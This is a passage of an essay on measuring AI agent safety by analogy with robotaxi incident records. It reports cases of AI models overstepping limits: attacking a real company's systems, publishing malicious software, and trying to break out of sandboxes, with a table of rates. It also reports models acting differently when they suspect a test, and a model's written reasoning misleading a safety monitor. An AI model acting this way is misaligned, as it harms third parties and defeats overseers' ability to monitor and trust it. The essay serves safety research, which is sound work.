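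Under California's frontier AI law, developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. The list doesn't include how much people had used the model. The state is due to start publishing annual summaries by January 2027, but CalMatters notes that they won't identify the models. The public therefore won't be able to rank models or track a single model's record.

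The EU's AI Act also requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). These reports could give investigators better evidence than news-based databases, which lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools.

### Harm without a collision

An agent can cause harm that nobody notices. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only after it identified more transcripts with internet access in August, which its first search had missed. A robotaxi company would normally learn on the same day of an accident as serious as a break-in, such as a car driving through a shop window.

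The severity of an agent's mistake depends on what the agent can access. The same deletion command might do no harm on a test copy but destroy months of work on a production server. Harm can also spread after the agent has finished. In Anthropic's most worrying incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Police reports and insurance claims provide a rough benchmark for human drivers. Human programmers also delete databases by mistake, but there is no comparable public record of how often they do it per hour of work. A company can compare an agent with its own staff on a narrow task, though the result may not apply to other tasks.

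### Copies, attackers and unfamiliar tasks

In Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The four attacks are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, as with the two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup.

Shared faults can also remove the small events that would give warning of a large one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of deleting a customer's data. If the copies fail independently, the company will see about one deletion a day and soon investigate. But if the fault appears only when a service they all use changes in a particular way, all 1,000 copies might delete data on the same day, about once every three years. The average rate is the same, but with the shared fault the company has a 69% chance of seeing no deletions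 in its first year.

Attackers weaken the link further. An agent might by chance encounter a web page that tricks it into leaking data only once in ten million visits, but an attacker who discovers the trick can use it every time. A low accident rate in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of safety against attack. Passing security tests is likewise poor evidence of safety in ordinary use. All 1,054 security tests that Kumar and colleagues examined involved an attacker, but their registry includes 92 failures without one, 87 of which caused actual harm.

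People also use AI to harm others when the AI hasn't malfunctioned. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which a police officer reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman. A rise in such cases would matter, but it wouldn't show that AI systems had become less reliable.

Finally, general-purpose agents face a much wider range of tasks than driving systems do, so the heavy tail of rare, unfamiliar situations is probably worse. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic's four incidents happened when such exercises arose by accident.

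### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test, whereas a robotaxi's braking shouldn't depend on whether an engineer is assessing it.

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of them and measured how often each model misbehaved. In one, the model had to retrieve hidden data but could only do so by going outside the exercise's permitted scope. "Severely harmful" actions included planting malicious software and breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model couldn't finish a coding task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

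| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, so the milder misbehavior did not show which of these models were more dangerous. This is weak evidence against a link, because there were only eight models and the two exercises were quite different. Still, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of its runs in the other exercise, so a developer that had looked only at sandbox attempts would have been far too optimistic about it.

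Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly indicated that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached this conclusion less often and did less harm when they reached it. The fall from 82% to about a third therefore combines a change in how models interpret the situation with a change in what they will do in it.

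Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Test awareness can also make a model behave better, the opposite of its effect in Anthropic's simulations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work on one task, but they suggest that an obvious test could make a new model look much more honest than it is.

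Test awareness has no simple correction, because a simulation might exaggerate harmful behavior if models treat the victims as fictional, or hide it if models behave better when they think they are being tested. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

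In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against ignoring bad behavior whenever a model says the situation is simulated. In AISI's replications, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation was a poor excuse.

### Why agents may be easier to study

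Agents' work leaves a detailed text record, which is a large advantage over cars. In Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A robotaxi company can also search its recordings, but engineers have to reconstruct what other road users would have done.

Developers can also rerun an agent repeatedly from any point in a transcript. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the same model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was mostly luck. Replays can measure how likely a small event was to become serious much more directly than a reviewer's judgment can.

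They can also help identify a cause, because researchers can change one detail and rerun the incident, which they can't do with a real crash like the one in Tempe. Anthropic edited the transcript of Mythos 5's attack to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

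Most of Anthropic's reruns covered only a single step, though. A longer rerun needs a simulation of how outside systems and people would respond, which again raises the possibility that the model will realize it is being tested. A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads the log. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the attack, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from what the monitor saw, the monitor flagged about 50%.

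Despite its good records, Anthropic did not foresee the incidents. It had already described milder forms of the same two problems, recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. For example, Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business simulation. Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of known failures, but its pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect anything this serious. "Recklessness" is also too broad a description for engineers to know what to repair, as "a conflict with a pedestrian" was at Cruise.

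Because of the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". That is a judgment that can't be checked against outcomes, since there have been no such catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that dangerous tendencies change suddenly as models grow, in which case even an accurate record of older models could be a poor guide to newer ones.

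### Lessons that still apply

Reviewers can sort agent incidents by the harm they could have caused, much like sorting events by serious injury or fatality (SIF) potential. They can ask what the agent could have reached with its permissions, and whether anything other than luck stopped it. An agent that deletes a test file after being told not to touch it deserves more attention than one that makes a hundred spelling mistakes. At present, only the companies involved can do this sorting well. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the level of tool access for any of their 487 records.

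Developers also need to record how often an agent could have caused a given kind of harm. For database deletions, this means counting the tasks in which an agent could have deleted a live database. Each model version needs its own count because an update can change how an agent behaves, as it can with a robotaxi. Regulators could ask for these counts in incident reports without requiring companies to publish their customers' data.

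A fix needs testing in situations other than the one that prompted it. By Anthropic's figures, a model that had stopped trying to leave the sandbox could still have planted malicious software in a different exercise. Anthropic has added its simulations of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests, which should catch an exact repeat. But a future model may recognize the simulations, so a lower rate in those tests would be more convincing if the same behavior also became rarer in logs of real work.
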